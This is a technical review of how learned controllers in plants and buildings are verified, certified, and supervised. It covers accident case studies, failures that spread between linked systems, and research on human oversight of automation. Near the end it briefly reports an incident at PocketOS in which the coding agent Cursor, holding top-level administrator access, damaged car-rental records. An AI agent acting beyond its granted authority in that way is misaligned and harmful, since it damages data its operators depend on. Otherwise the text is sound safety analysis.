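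The training method greatly affects how hard a policy is to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the ordinary way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of nearby states. Both controllers passed. A company that intends to verify its policy would therefore benefit from considering verification when it chooses a training method.

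### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Engineers can avoid analysing a neural network by running a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, in its place. A decision tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a way to train such trees and check them on small problems, including a toy version of the video game Pong. Its check of a pole-balancing controller still relied on several approximations.

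An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, applied the idea to heating and cooling in a simulated building with five zones:

1. They trained a neural network on the building's records to predict a zone's temperature, and used an optimiser to choose setpoints from the predictions.
2. The optimiser searched at random, so it could choose different setpoints in identical conditions. In one test, such an optimiser picked both the highest and the lowest heating setpoint, 22 and 15 °C, more than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers ran theirs repeatedly in each situation and kept the most frequent choice.
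3. They fitted a decision tree to these choices. It had six inputs: the zone's temperature, four weather measurements and the number of occupants.
4. For each leaf, software calculated the range of inputs that leads there. It then checked that the setpoint was below the current temperature if the zone was too warm, and above it if the zone was too cold.

All 599 leaves of the Pittsburgh tree passed. Of the 1,646 leaves in the Tucson tree, 88 broke the rule for cold zones. The software replaced each faulty setpoint with the middle of the comfort range. This kind of repair is much harder in a neural network, where changing one weight affects the output in many situations.

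Over a simulated January, the simpler tree policies saved 149.6 and 71.8 kWh in the two cities compared with the building's default controller, more than the 129.6 and 32.5 kWh saved by the best earlier learned method. The proof applies to the policy that actually runs, because the tree completely replaces the original controller.

However, the proof guarantees only that the controller commands a change in the right direction when a zone is already outside the comfort range. It does not guarantee that the heater is powerful enough to bring the zone back. An and colleagues used sampling to estimate the probability that a comfortable zone would stay comfortable, and got 94.6 per cent for Pittsburgh and 95.1 per cent for Tucson.

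Those probabilities cover only one 15-minute step. An and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to looking further ahead, but a zone has more opportunities to leave the range in eight steps than in one. If each step had an independent 94.6 per cent chance of success, a zone would stay comfortable for two hours only 64 per cent of the time. Successive steps are not independent, so the true figure may be quite different, and the one-step result is not enough to calculate it.

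### A certificate for a multi-zone heating system

In August 2026, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, reported a certificate for a neural network with 84 inputs. It sets heating and cooling targets every ten minutes for eight zones in a simulation of houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. The study's two headline results are an energy saving of 27.6 per cent and a certificate with a safety margin of 2.003 °C, but they belong to different policies. SAC and PPO in the table are two standard RL algorithms:

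| Controller | Energy saving compared with the rules | Time with any zone outside 20–26 °C | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | – | 46.6% | None |
| SAC policy | 27.6% | 37.8% | None |
| PPO policy | 2.4% | 15.4% | None |
| PPO policy retrained for comfort | Not reported | None in the simulated year | Margin of 2.003 °C |

The reward for the retrained policy put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort. Policies trained with more weight on energy tend to run closer to the comfort limits and react more sharply to small changes, which makes them harder to certify. The 27.6 per cent saving is therefore no evidence that a certified policy would save energy.

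The simulator provides no simple equation like the one for the room, so Ziadi and colleagues reasoned from the states that the simulation had visited. If the policy works well in one state, it should work nearly as well in a similar state, provided that a small difference between them cannot lead to a large difference in temperature one step later. A Lipschitz constant puts a number on this. It is the largest change in an output per unit of change in an input. The certificate combines several of them into a buffer r:

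$$r = L_z\varepsilon_z + L_{\bar z}\varepsilon_{\bar z} + L_uL_\theta\varepsilon_x + L_w\varepsilon_w$$

Each ε is the distance to the nearest visited state, and each L measures how strongly a difference of that kind can affect the next temperatures. The four terms cover differences in zone temperature (0.37 °C), in other measurements such as weather (0.28 °C), in the policy's response (0.33 °C) and in outside disturbances (0.02 °C), for a total of 0.997 °C.

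The theorem requires the buffer to be smaller than 3 °C, which is half the width of the comfort band, and every simulated temperature to stay at least one buffer away from the limits. The margin of 2.003 °C is 3 °C minus the buffer of 0.997 °C. It does not measure how far the rooms are from their limits, and would be the same if a room were at exactly 26 °C.

The second condition requires all temperatures to stay between about 21.0 and 25.0 °C. Ziadi and colleagues report only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, so the published results do not show that the theorem applies.

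A more serious problem is that the theorem requires every possible state to lie close to a visited one, but the study measured the distances ε from each visited state to its nearest visited neighbour. Suppose a simulation visits many temperatures between 20 and 21 °C and many between 24 and 25 °C, but none between those ranges. Neighbouring points may be only 0.01 degrees apart, yet 22.5 °C is 1.5 degrees from the nearest one. Covering every combination of eight zone temperatures at the reported distance of 0.0107 °C would take at least 10¹⁹ points, but a simulated year contains only 52,560 points.

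Most of the Lipschitz constants also came from simulation data, as the steepest response observed between similar states, so the true maximum could be higher. Only the constant for the policy itself, 8.3, is a guaranteed upper limit. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of these estimates and on the conditions they cover. The retrained policy's simulated year without a comfort violation is encouraging, but it does not prove invariance.

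### Certifying a policy by sampling

Sampling treats the plant as a black box that takes a policy and returns a result, so the number of variables matters much less. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 12 that the controller can adjust.

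Engineers first write a contract that states the conditions the policy must handle and how often it may fail. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent involved stress such as sensor noise, delay or drift. Each simulated run receives a score of up to 1, which falls if the policy breaks limits, has very bad worst cases or recovers slowly. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a policy is unsafe if more than 5 per cent of its runs fail.

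Most random tests reveal little, because the policy either passes easily or fails badly. DEPLOY-RL looks for conditions near the boundary between passing and failing. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score μ in conditions that nobody has tried yet, with an uncertainty σ. The software then tests the conditions x with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -\,|\mu(x)-0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

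The first term favours conditions near the threshold, the second favours those where the model is unsure, and w is larger for conditions that the contract makes likely. The constants β and γ set the balance between the terms. This search took 152 runs per policy on average, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest runs and 280 to 320 for two others.

A small neural network then turns the results into an estimate p̂, which is meant to be high for unsafe policies and low for safe ones. Because this estimate may be too low, DEPLOY-RL adds a margin to it. The result is a *conformal bound*, a prediction plus a margin taken from the errors in earlier cases with known outcomes. The calculation works as follows:

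1. Take 500 other policies, run each one in fresh conditions drawn from the contract, and record whether it is safe or unsafe.
2. Calculate by how much the network underestimated each one. This error is 1 − p̂ for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one.
3. Sort the errors and take the 451st smallest as the margin q. With 500 earlier cases, a new case then has at most a 10 per cent chance of a larger error, provided that it is exchangeable with them. Exchangeable means that the cases could have come in any order with equal probability, so nothing sets the new one apart.

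The policy may be deployed if the sum of p̂ and q is at most 5 per cent, and is rejected if p̂ alone is above 5 per cent. Otherwise, the system abstains and a PID or MPC controller runs the plant.

In the simulations, 4.4 per cent of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the baseline that Jang and colleagues treat as the best. DEPLOY-RL's rate was 3.7 per cent for papermaking and 5.1 per cent for Tennessee Eastman. It reached a definite verdict for 88.6 per cent of policies, compared with 79.8 per cent for the baseline. DEPLOY-RL's safety advantage was smaller when the researchers adjusted every method to decide 85 per cent of cases. Under that condition, 4.8 per cent of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 7.2 per cent for the closest competitor.

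### What the 10 per cent guarantee means

The guarantee concerns the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe:

$$P(\text{approved and unsafe}) \le 0.10$$

A plant manager with an approved policy needs a different number, the probability that this policy is unsafe given its approval. To get it, divide by the share of policies that receive approval. If half of all policies do, the guarantee permits

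$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{approved}) \le \frac{0.10}{0.50} = 0.20$$

The guarantee would then still hold if up to 20 per cent of approved policies were unsafe. If only a fifth of policies received approval, that limit would rise to 50 per cent. The measured figure of 4.4 per cent is much lower, but it comes from experiments on two simulated processes, and the theorem does not guarantee it elsewhere.

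The guarantee can also be easy to satisfy. Suppose that only 40 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe. At least 460 of the errors are then zero, so the 451st smallest is zero and so is the margin. This is consistent with the theorem, because if 8 per cent of policies are unsafe, approving them all keeps the probability below 10 per cent. Readers of such a certificate therefore need to know how many of the calibration policies were unsafe.

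Of the guarantee's assumptions, exchangeability is the one that ordinary engineering practice is most likely to violate. Jang and colleagues obtained their calibration policies by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. A company would probably also train many policies, but submit only the one that looked best. Suppose it has 20 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of looking safe. The chance that at least one looks safe, and is therefore submitted, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. To restore the guarantee, each calibration case would also have to be the best of 20, which means training 10,000 policies.

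A simpler test avoids the problem. Engineers choose one policy by any method before the test, then run it in fresh conditions drawn from the contract. By the 3/n rule, if it completes 60 runs without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than about 5 per cent of such conditions. However, this test rejects many acceptable policies. A policy that fails in 3 per cent of conditions has only a 16 per cent chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. A test with more runs and a few permitted failures would reject fewer acceptable policies.

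### When the plant or the conditions change

Both kinds of certificate apply only to a particular policy, a particular model of the plant and a stated range of conditions. If an open window doubles the room's heat loss, the equation becomes T′ = 0.8T + 0.2T_out + u. With the same policy, an outdoor temperature of 0 °C and no network error, the room now settles at 17.6 °C. The original proof is still correct for the room with the window closed, but it does not cover this case.

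Statistical certificates also become less reliable when conditions differ from the contract. Under DEPLOY-RL, a 10 per cent difference raised the share of unsafe approvals from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. A 30 per cent difference raised it to 19.4 per cent, or 9.2 per cent with continual recalibration on new data. The share was 12 to 15 per cent when the system was moved from one process to the other without being adapted. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the digital twin against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before it takes control.

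A controller that retrains every night, like the one in the Trane trials, needs a new certificate each time. This is easier if the proof treats the network and the plant separately. In the room example, a verifier would only have to confirm that the new network stays within 0.95 of the linear law, and the rest of the proof would still hold.

Engineers can also check the plant model during operation by comparing its predictions with measurements, as Cao and Bansal's guard does. With the window open, a prediction made at 21 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors would be off by about two degrees after one step, which is easy to notice. A sensor that reads two degrees too high is much harder to detect this way, because the current reading and the next one contain the same error. The prediction is off by only 0.2 degrees, which could easily pass for ordinary model error. The room needs a second sensor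 to reveal the fault.

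## Accident reports and how failures spread through linked equipment

A proof about one controller assumes that disturbances from outside its own equipment stay within known bounds, as the room example did with the weather. On a real site, a fault in a neighbouring unit can cause disturbances outside those bounds. Accident reports are the best evidence of how faults spread between units, because no company would deliberately cause a major accident to study this. The accidents that investigators have studied most closely happened under conventional controls, but they are still relevant because a blocked pipe or a failed power supply affects neighbouring equipment in the same way whatever caused it.

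### Material with nowhere to go

When one station on a production line stops, the stations after it run out of parts (starvation) and the stations before it run out of room (blocking). On an assembly line, both usually only reduce output, but in a chemical plant blocking can be dangerous because liquid may keep flowing into a vessel that it cannot leave.

A failure spread through linked equipment at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel behind the valve until liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas to a flame. The line could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.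 HSE also criticised the control-room displays, which gave no overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The accident did not involve a learned controller, but one could have made the same mistake. If 100 cubic metres an hour enter a vessel and none leave, the vessel is filling, whatever the valve's indicator shows. A policy that receives the indicator reading but not the flow rates in and out cannot detect this.

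On 23 March 2005, an overfilled distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City led to an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reported on the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). This accident also involved no learned controller. Operators were restarting the tower, which was about 170 feet (52 metres) tall. The procedure was to hold the liquid at about six and a half feet, but the operator closed the outlet valve by hand. The level transmitter measured only about the bottom ten feet. Once the liquid had risen past that, the transmitter kept giving a plausible reading, which slowly fell while the tower filled.

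The level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve had all been malfunctioning before the start-up, and CSB investigators concluded that the tower should not have been started. The alarm was meant to provide a backup if the indicator gave a bad reading, but the site had left both the indicator and the alarm unrepaired.

Operators had also come to overfill the tower routinely, filling it above the transmitter's range in most of the 19 start-ups between 2000 and 2005. An AI controller trained on those records could easily have learned to do the same because the earlier start-ups had not ended in an explosion. All the deaths in 2005 occurred in or around work trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from the release. Moving the trailers would have protected the people in them even if every control on the tower had failed.

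### Buffers and second attempts

A chain of tasks can fail often even if each task rarely does. Ten tasks in a row that each succeed 96 per cent of the time, like the brackets in the Mercedes-Benz example, all succeed only about 66 per cent of the time if failures are independent and nothing corrects them. The result depends heavily on whether the robot can recover:

| After a failed task | Success per task | All ten succeed |
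|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 96% | 66% |
| A second attempt, which works half the time because the cause is still there | 98% | 82% |
| A second attempt, which works 96% of the time, but the robot notices only 80% of its failures | 99.1% | 91% |
| A second attempt after every failure, which works 96% of the time | 99.8% | 98% |

Noticing a failure is therefore almost as important as being able to correct it. A dropped bracket is easy to detect, but a wrong bracket in the right container may look like a success.

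If a production line has ten stations that each run 96 per cent of the time, stop independently and have no buffer storage between them, the whole line runs about 66 per cent of the time. With large buffers, output can approach 96 per cent of full speed, because the other stations can keep working while one is under repair.

A buffer between two stations has to be partly full to protect both. Suppose it holds up to 30 parts and each station handles two a minute. If it is half full, either station can stop for seven and a half minutes before the other has to. If it is full, the later station can run for 15 minutes after the earlier one stops, but the earlier one has to stop as soon as the later one does. Buffers also delay the discovery of defects. If the earlier station starts making bad parts while the buffer is full, the first bad one reaches the next station 15 minutes later, with another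 30 bad parts waiting behind it.

### Shared cooling and power

Units that work independently can still depend on one supply of cold water or electricity. On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading in gold, oil, interest rates and other markets. The outage at the exchange operator CME lasted more than ten hours. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CyrusOne, which owns the site, blamed human error, and the article mentions no learned controller.

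CME added that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage. A rule agreed beforehand, such as switching after 30 minutes without normal cooling, would have made the decision less dependent on that forecast.

Chillers that share a load can also overload each other. If four chillers each run at 70 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other three have to run at 93 per cent. If a second fails, the remaining two would each need to run at 140 per cent, so the water warms even though half the chillers still work.

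Having spare machines helps less if they all need the same component. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describe the failure of one inverter in an uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that bridges the gap until generators start. All three of the laboratory's sets of chillers and water pumps stopped, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. When the slides were written, nobody knew why all three sets had stopped. The slides describe an electrical fault, not a controller's decision.

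### Backups that fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several units or safeguards together because they share a component, a sensor, software or an assumption. Engineers often estimate its effect with a factor β, the share of each unit's failures that also disable the others. If each of two cooling systems is unavailable with probability p when needed, then

$$P(\text{both unavailable})\approx \beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

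If two cooling systems are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time and share no causes of failure, both are unavailable 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the failures have shared causes, this rises to about 0.108 per cent, nearly eleven times as high. Adding a third system with the same shared causes would only reduce it to about 0.100 per cent, so separating the power supplies or the software is worth much more than buying a third system.

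In August 2023, Toyota's servers for processing parts orders ran out of disk space during maintenance and stopped. The backup ran on the same system, so it failed in a similar way, Toyota later explained. By the evening shift of 29 August, 28 lines at all 14 of its plants in Japan had stopped, according to an earlier notice from Toyota. The interruption reduced output by about 13,000 cars, TechSpot reported. The machines on the lines could still work, but they had no parts. Toyota ruled out a cyberattack, and nothing in its account involves a learned controller.

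Weather can be a common cause as well. The London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' ran 371 older IT systems in two data centres, each designed to take over if the other failed. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in Britain reached 40 °C, both overheated, so neither could take over for the other, and the effects lasted for months, according to Computer Weekly. Four years later, chillers failed in record heat at the data centre of a hospital in Portsmouth, which had to postpone some appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). Neither failure has any reported connection to a learned controller.

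The closest parallel to a learned controller in a data centre is a control system that Amazon Web Services (AWS) used in Tokyo, which failed on 23 August 2019. It operated and optimised the cooling equipment, and ran on several computers so that one could replace another. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Tech Monitor, the system stopped responding because a bug in a supplier's code caused too many exchanges with the cooling equipment while control was moving away from one computer.

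The cooling equipment was supposed to run at maximum whenever it lost contact with the control system, but in part of the site it shut down instead. Engineers then tried a "purge" mode that expels hot air quickly, but it also failed (The Stack, 2026). Staff had little information about the cooling, so they had to inspect and reset the equipment by hand. They found that some of the small industrial computers that run the air-handling units had also stopped responding. The heat and loss of power damaged some servers beyond repair.

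AWS blamed conventional software, but any learned controller with a fallback could have the same problem. The fallback may look sound in a design drawing but depend on a device that stops along with the main controller. Engineers can check for this by disconnecting the controller while the building is cool and plenty of staff are present.

Software can also carry a fault between sites that have no physical connection. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file crashed software at the internet company Cloudflare and disrupted major websites for more than three hours. Data Center World estimates that about 20 per cent of the world's websites use Cloudflare in some way. A company that sends a new policy to all its plants at once takes a similar risk. If it updates one plant a day and a bad policy causes noticeable problems within hours, it can stop the rollout before the fault reaches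 a second plant.

### Controllers that compete

Controllers can counteract each other even when each one is working correctly. Large data centres often have several air-conditioning units that each control humidity. Relative humidity depends on temperature, so units in different parts of the room may measure different values even when the air contains the same amount of moisture. One unit then adds moisture while another removes it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (2017) notes that steam humidifiers also heat the air, so the cooling equipment has to remove that heat.

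Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency programme, calls this "CRAC fighting", after the initials of computer room air conditioners. Its solution, which needs no machine learning, is for the operator to turn off humidity control in most of the units and leave it on in two that are far apart, or in just one if the data centre is small.

Competition can also make a shared supply unstable. Suppose that n identical controllers all measure the same error e in the pressure of a chilled-water pipe, and each makes a correction large enough to remove 80 per cent of it. The error at the next step is

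$$e'=(1-0.8\,n)\,e$$

One controller acting alone leaves 20 per cent of the error. Two acting together overshoot by 60 per cent, so the pressure swings above and below its target but settles. Three overshoot by 140 per cent, and the swings grow at every step. Any one of the controllers, or any two together, would pass a test.

A policy that trains alone can develop this weakness, because it learns to correct the whole error by itself. There is little public evidence on how separately trained controllers behave together in a real plant, but simulations provide some related evidence. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation, a single advanced controller was enough to raise the neighbouring zone's heating cost. Nogueira and Skogestad's selectors prevented conflicts over one actuator in their simulated barn, but a selector at each actuator would not stop two controllers from disturbing each other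 through a shared pipe.

The best-documented recent conflict between automated controllers took place in software. AWS keeps a directory that tells computers where to find its DynamoDB database. One program writes plans for updating the directory, and three others, which work independently for reliability, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how they emptied the main entry on 19 October 2025:

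1. One of the three programs checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then met unusually long delays.
2. A second program applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first program finally wrote its plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second program deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed all the addresses and left the directory in a state that none of the three could repair.

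Two supervisory programs that write to the same setpoint could make the same error, although AWS mentions no learned controller and the programs in its outage moved no equipment. If one program checks the temperature, waits ten minutes for a reply from a cloud service and then sends its command, it is acting on an outdated reading. A safer design repeats the check when the program writes the setpoint.

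### Faults that come back round

The directory was working again at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the fault began, but AWS could not launch new virtual servers normally until 1:50 p.m. During the fault, a management program had lost its registrations with many physical servers. When it tried to renew them all, the work took so long that registrations expired before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program to clear the queue.

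A production line has the same problem if defective parts go back for another attempt. If F new parts arrive each hour and a fraction r of all the parts processed has to return, the station's load is

$$\text{load}=\frac{F}{1-r}$$

Suppose that 80 new parts arrive each hour at a station that can process 100. If 10 per cent of the parts it processes have to return, the load is 89 parts an hour, which the station can handle. If 25 per cent return, the load is 107, and the queue grows until someone reduces the supply of new parts. A plant that raises its intake to 95 parts an hour to use the station fully can tolerate a return rate of only 5 per cent.

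Heat can also circulate, as it did at Texas City, where hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the cold liquid going in. This normally saves energy. But when the operator opened the outlet to lower the level, which was the right correction but came late, the incoming liquid became hotter, and the extra boiling helped push liquid out of the top.

Two units can destabilise each other even if each is stable alone. Let x and y be their errors. Each controller halves its own error at every step, but 0.6 of each unit's error reaches the other through a shared stream:

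$$x'=0.5x+0.6y,\qquad y'=0.6x+0.5y$$

Adding the two equations gives x′ + y′ = 1.1(x + y), so the total error grows by 10 per cent a step. After 24 steps, or two hours if the controllers act every five minutes, it is nearly ten times as large. Without the link, each error would fall below a thousandth of its original size within ten steps, so testing each unit by itself would not reveal the problem.

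Engineers might put a mixing tank in each direction to smooth the flow. Suppose the tanks start clean and replace a tenth of their contents at each step. They could also send half of the bad material to a separate holding tank, so that only 0.3 of each error reaches the other unit:

| Link between the units | Eventual change in total error per step | Total error after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% rise | 9.8 times the original |
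| Mixing tanks | 1.6% rise | 0.27 times the original |
| Half the bad material diverted | 20% fall | 0.005 times the original |

With the mixing tanks, the total error falls to about a fifth of its original size in six steps, then starts to grow. After about 105 steps, or nearly nine hours, it is larger than at the start. The tanks only delay the error, because everything that enters them eventually comes out. Someone who tested this arrangement for only two hours would wrongly conclude that it works. In a real plant, the delay is still useful if someone uses it to find the cause.

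### Do learned controllers make spread more likely?

The strongest reason to expect failures to spread further under AI controllers is that copies of a policy share its mistakes. Running one policy on 34 similar columns would quickly collect 300,000 hours of evidence, but any flaw in the policy would be present on all 34. If rare weather triggered the flaw, columns in the same region could fail on the same day. Plants that use an LLM supervisor also depend on its supplier, and an update could change the behaviour of many unrelated plants at once. Conventional software from one supplier has this problem too, as the failure in Tokyo shows, but engineers can read its rules and correct the faulty one.

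An optimiser may also remove slack that nobody wrote down as a requirement. The four chillers at 70 per cent could still carry the load if one failed. If a controller finds that three chillers at 93 per cent use less energy, one failure leaves the other two able to supply only about 71 per cent of the cooling needed until the fourth starts. A controller penalised for stored parts learns to keep buffers nearly empty. The Trane controller showed this tendency in a small way when it raised a setpoint until the measured water temperature was exactly at its limit. Any good optimiser would do the same, even one that does not learn. The remedy is to state the reserve as a constraint, for example that the running chillers must be able to carry the load if any one of them stops.

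Learned controllers could also reduce the spread of failures by responding earlier and coordinating their responses. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing software agents for buildings that share information, work towards a common goal and help to diagnose faults. Suppose, in the two-unit example, that each controller receives data on the other's error in time to cancel a third of the error that would reach its own unit. The fraction passed on falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the total error shrinks by 10 per cent a step instead of growing by 10 per cent, and about 8 per cent of the original error remains after 24 steps.

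But this benefit depends on the communication link. If the link fails, the error starts growing again, and communication caused most of the control failures in Wang and Dong's long trial. A plant would be safer if its units stayed stable without the link and used it only to improve performance. Present evidence better supports the view that failures will spread more, because shared software has already stopped whole sites, while NIST's page describes a research plan and reports no measured reduction in failures.

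### Few recorded incidents with learned controllers

Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a learned controller or AI agent caused damage in a working plant are hard to find. The OECD's incident monitor lists some robot accidents. *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025) describes factory robots that damaged property and endangered workers during tests. *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 robot that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. The crane collapsed, and the robot narrowly missed the technicians. The first entry's summary does not name the factories, so the two entries may cover some of the same events.

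In August 2026, several humanoid robots lost control, hit barriers or broke at the waist during tests and rehearsals for two events in Beijing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). A crane was the only linked equipment known to have failed. It is uncertain how many of the robots used learned controllers. The OECD monitor counted one robot as an AI system because it used algorithms to balance and move by itself, but a conventional controller can also do this.

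AI agents have caused damage in software. Security Magazine published experts' comments on a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where the coding agent Cursor had top-level administrator access. The harm was limited to car-rental records. One commentator called this lucky and asked readers to imagine such an agent controlling a building's automation. The commentator proposed a separate layer that checks each command before it takes effect, which is essentially a runtime guard.

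The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This prediction does not count as an incident.

### What incident databases leave out

A fire at a warehouse in Erith, London, shows how hard it can be to classify an incident. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid where they move goods for the online grocer Ocado. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid and injured nobody, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Ocado credited its fire-containment measures, many of which followed a 2019 safety review. Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that about 100 firefighters attended with 15 fire engines. Although the damage was local, the site did not reopen until 18 July and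 customers lost their orders.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* uses press reports to classify the robot collision at Ocado's Erith warehouse as harm from an AI system. Ocado's statement does not specify whether a learned controller directed the robots. London Fire Brigade at first considered the cause unclear, according to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021). The entry is therefore evidence that linked robots can stop a warehouse, but not that a learned controller made them collide.

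The OECD's monitor has similar problems. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling units that wear out because computers running AI draw power so unevenly. The AI is the electrical load and does not control the damaged equipment. In OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), the monitor classed one article as an AI incident because of 94 recalls and fatal crashes, but classed other coverage of the same story as background on Ford's response, so a count of incidents can depend on which article is used. AI also generates the monitor's summaries, mostly from news stories, which rarely identify the controller, its version or the readings it received.

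News reports seldom cover events that safeguards stop in time, such as when a learned controller makes a dangerous move and an interlock shuts the plant down, with only some lost production. If, for illustration, each incident had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be an 8 per cent chance of hearing about none of 50 incidents (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Incident databases also do not record how many hours learned controllers have run, so nobody can use their entries to calculate a failure rate or compare it with the rate for conventional control.

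Even companies that publish detailed reports choose which events to cover. The Stack reported that overheating at an AWS data centre in Virginia in May 2026 cut power to servers and halted trading at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The latest summary on AWS's public list appears to be for the directory failure of October 2025. Without one for the May event, outsiders cannot tell whether the cooling controls contributed.

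Official investigations are slower and much rarer, but their detail remains useful for decades. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published 20 years after the Texas City accident, connects it with a later fatal release of naphtha at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. Investigators could compare accidents involving learned controllers in this way only if plants kept records of the policy version, sensor readings, commands and every intervention by a guard in the hours before each accident.

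## Studies of operators who supervise automation

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person at some point. After an interlock trips or a guard hands the plant to its fallback controller, an operator has to find out what went wrong. Some errors trigger no safeguard, so the operator must notice them, understand them and act before the plant reaches a limit. Psychologists studied this problem long before learned controllers existed, mainly in aircraft and conventionally automated plants.

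### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be handling faults and other unusual conditions. A designer who automates because people are unreliable still depends on them for the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

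Those tasks need skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched the screens for years may have become inexperienced again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own correction.

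Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen at ENEOS, where the staff who first supervised the learned controller had adjusted the valves by hand.

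An operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't had time to do this.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened, so operators can't realistically be expected to watch more closely. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

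The last step of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to learned controllers. A company installs automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

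Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies and contains few measurements. It also suggests that if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must reach them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow. Most neural networks do not meet this requirement.

### One error in 10,000 decisions

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, an error occurs about every 35 days. With four crews sharing the work equally, each operator would be on duty for an error about every 139 days. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take 2.4 hours a day, or about 83 hours for each error.

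Even a careful reviewer would mostly object to good decisions. Suppose an operator catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of the correct decisions. The probability that an objection is justified is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.0001}{0.9\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.009$$

The operator would be right about once in every 112 objections. Few operators would keep objecting with that record, and a manager who saw the lost savings might tell them to stop.

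Errors may also come in groups. If a faulty sensor makes every decision wrong for a day, the same average error rate would mean one such day every 27 years. A day of bad decisions is easier to notice than a single bad decision, but probably nobody on the crew would have seen such a day before. Gradual errors are harder to catch. When Rosenthal's supervisor followed a drifting purity, each new target was close to the last, so an operator who read only the latest proposal could have approved every step.

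Human approval of an AI controller's decisions is more practical when the decisions are slower or the review period is limited, as at ENEOS, where the system made recommendations for six months. Google's operators, however, found such work too laborious.

### What happens when the automation fails

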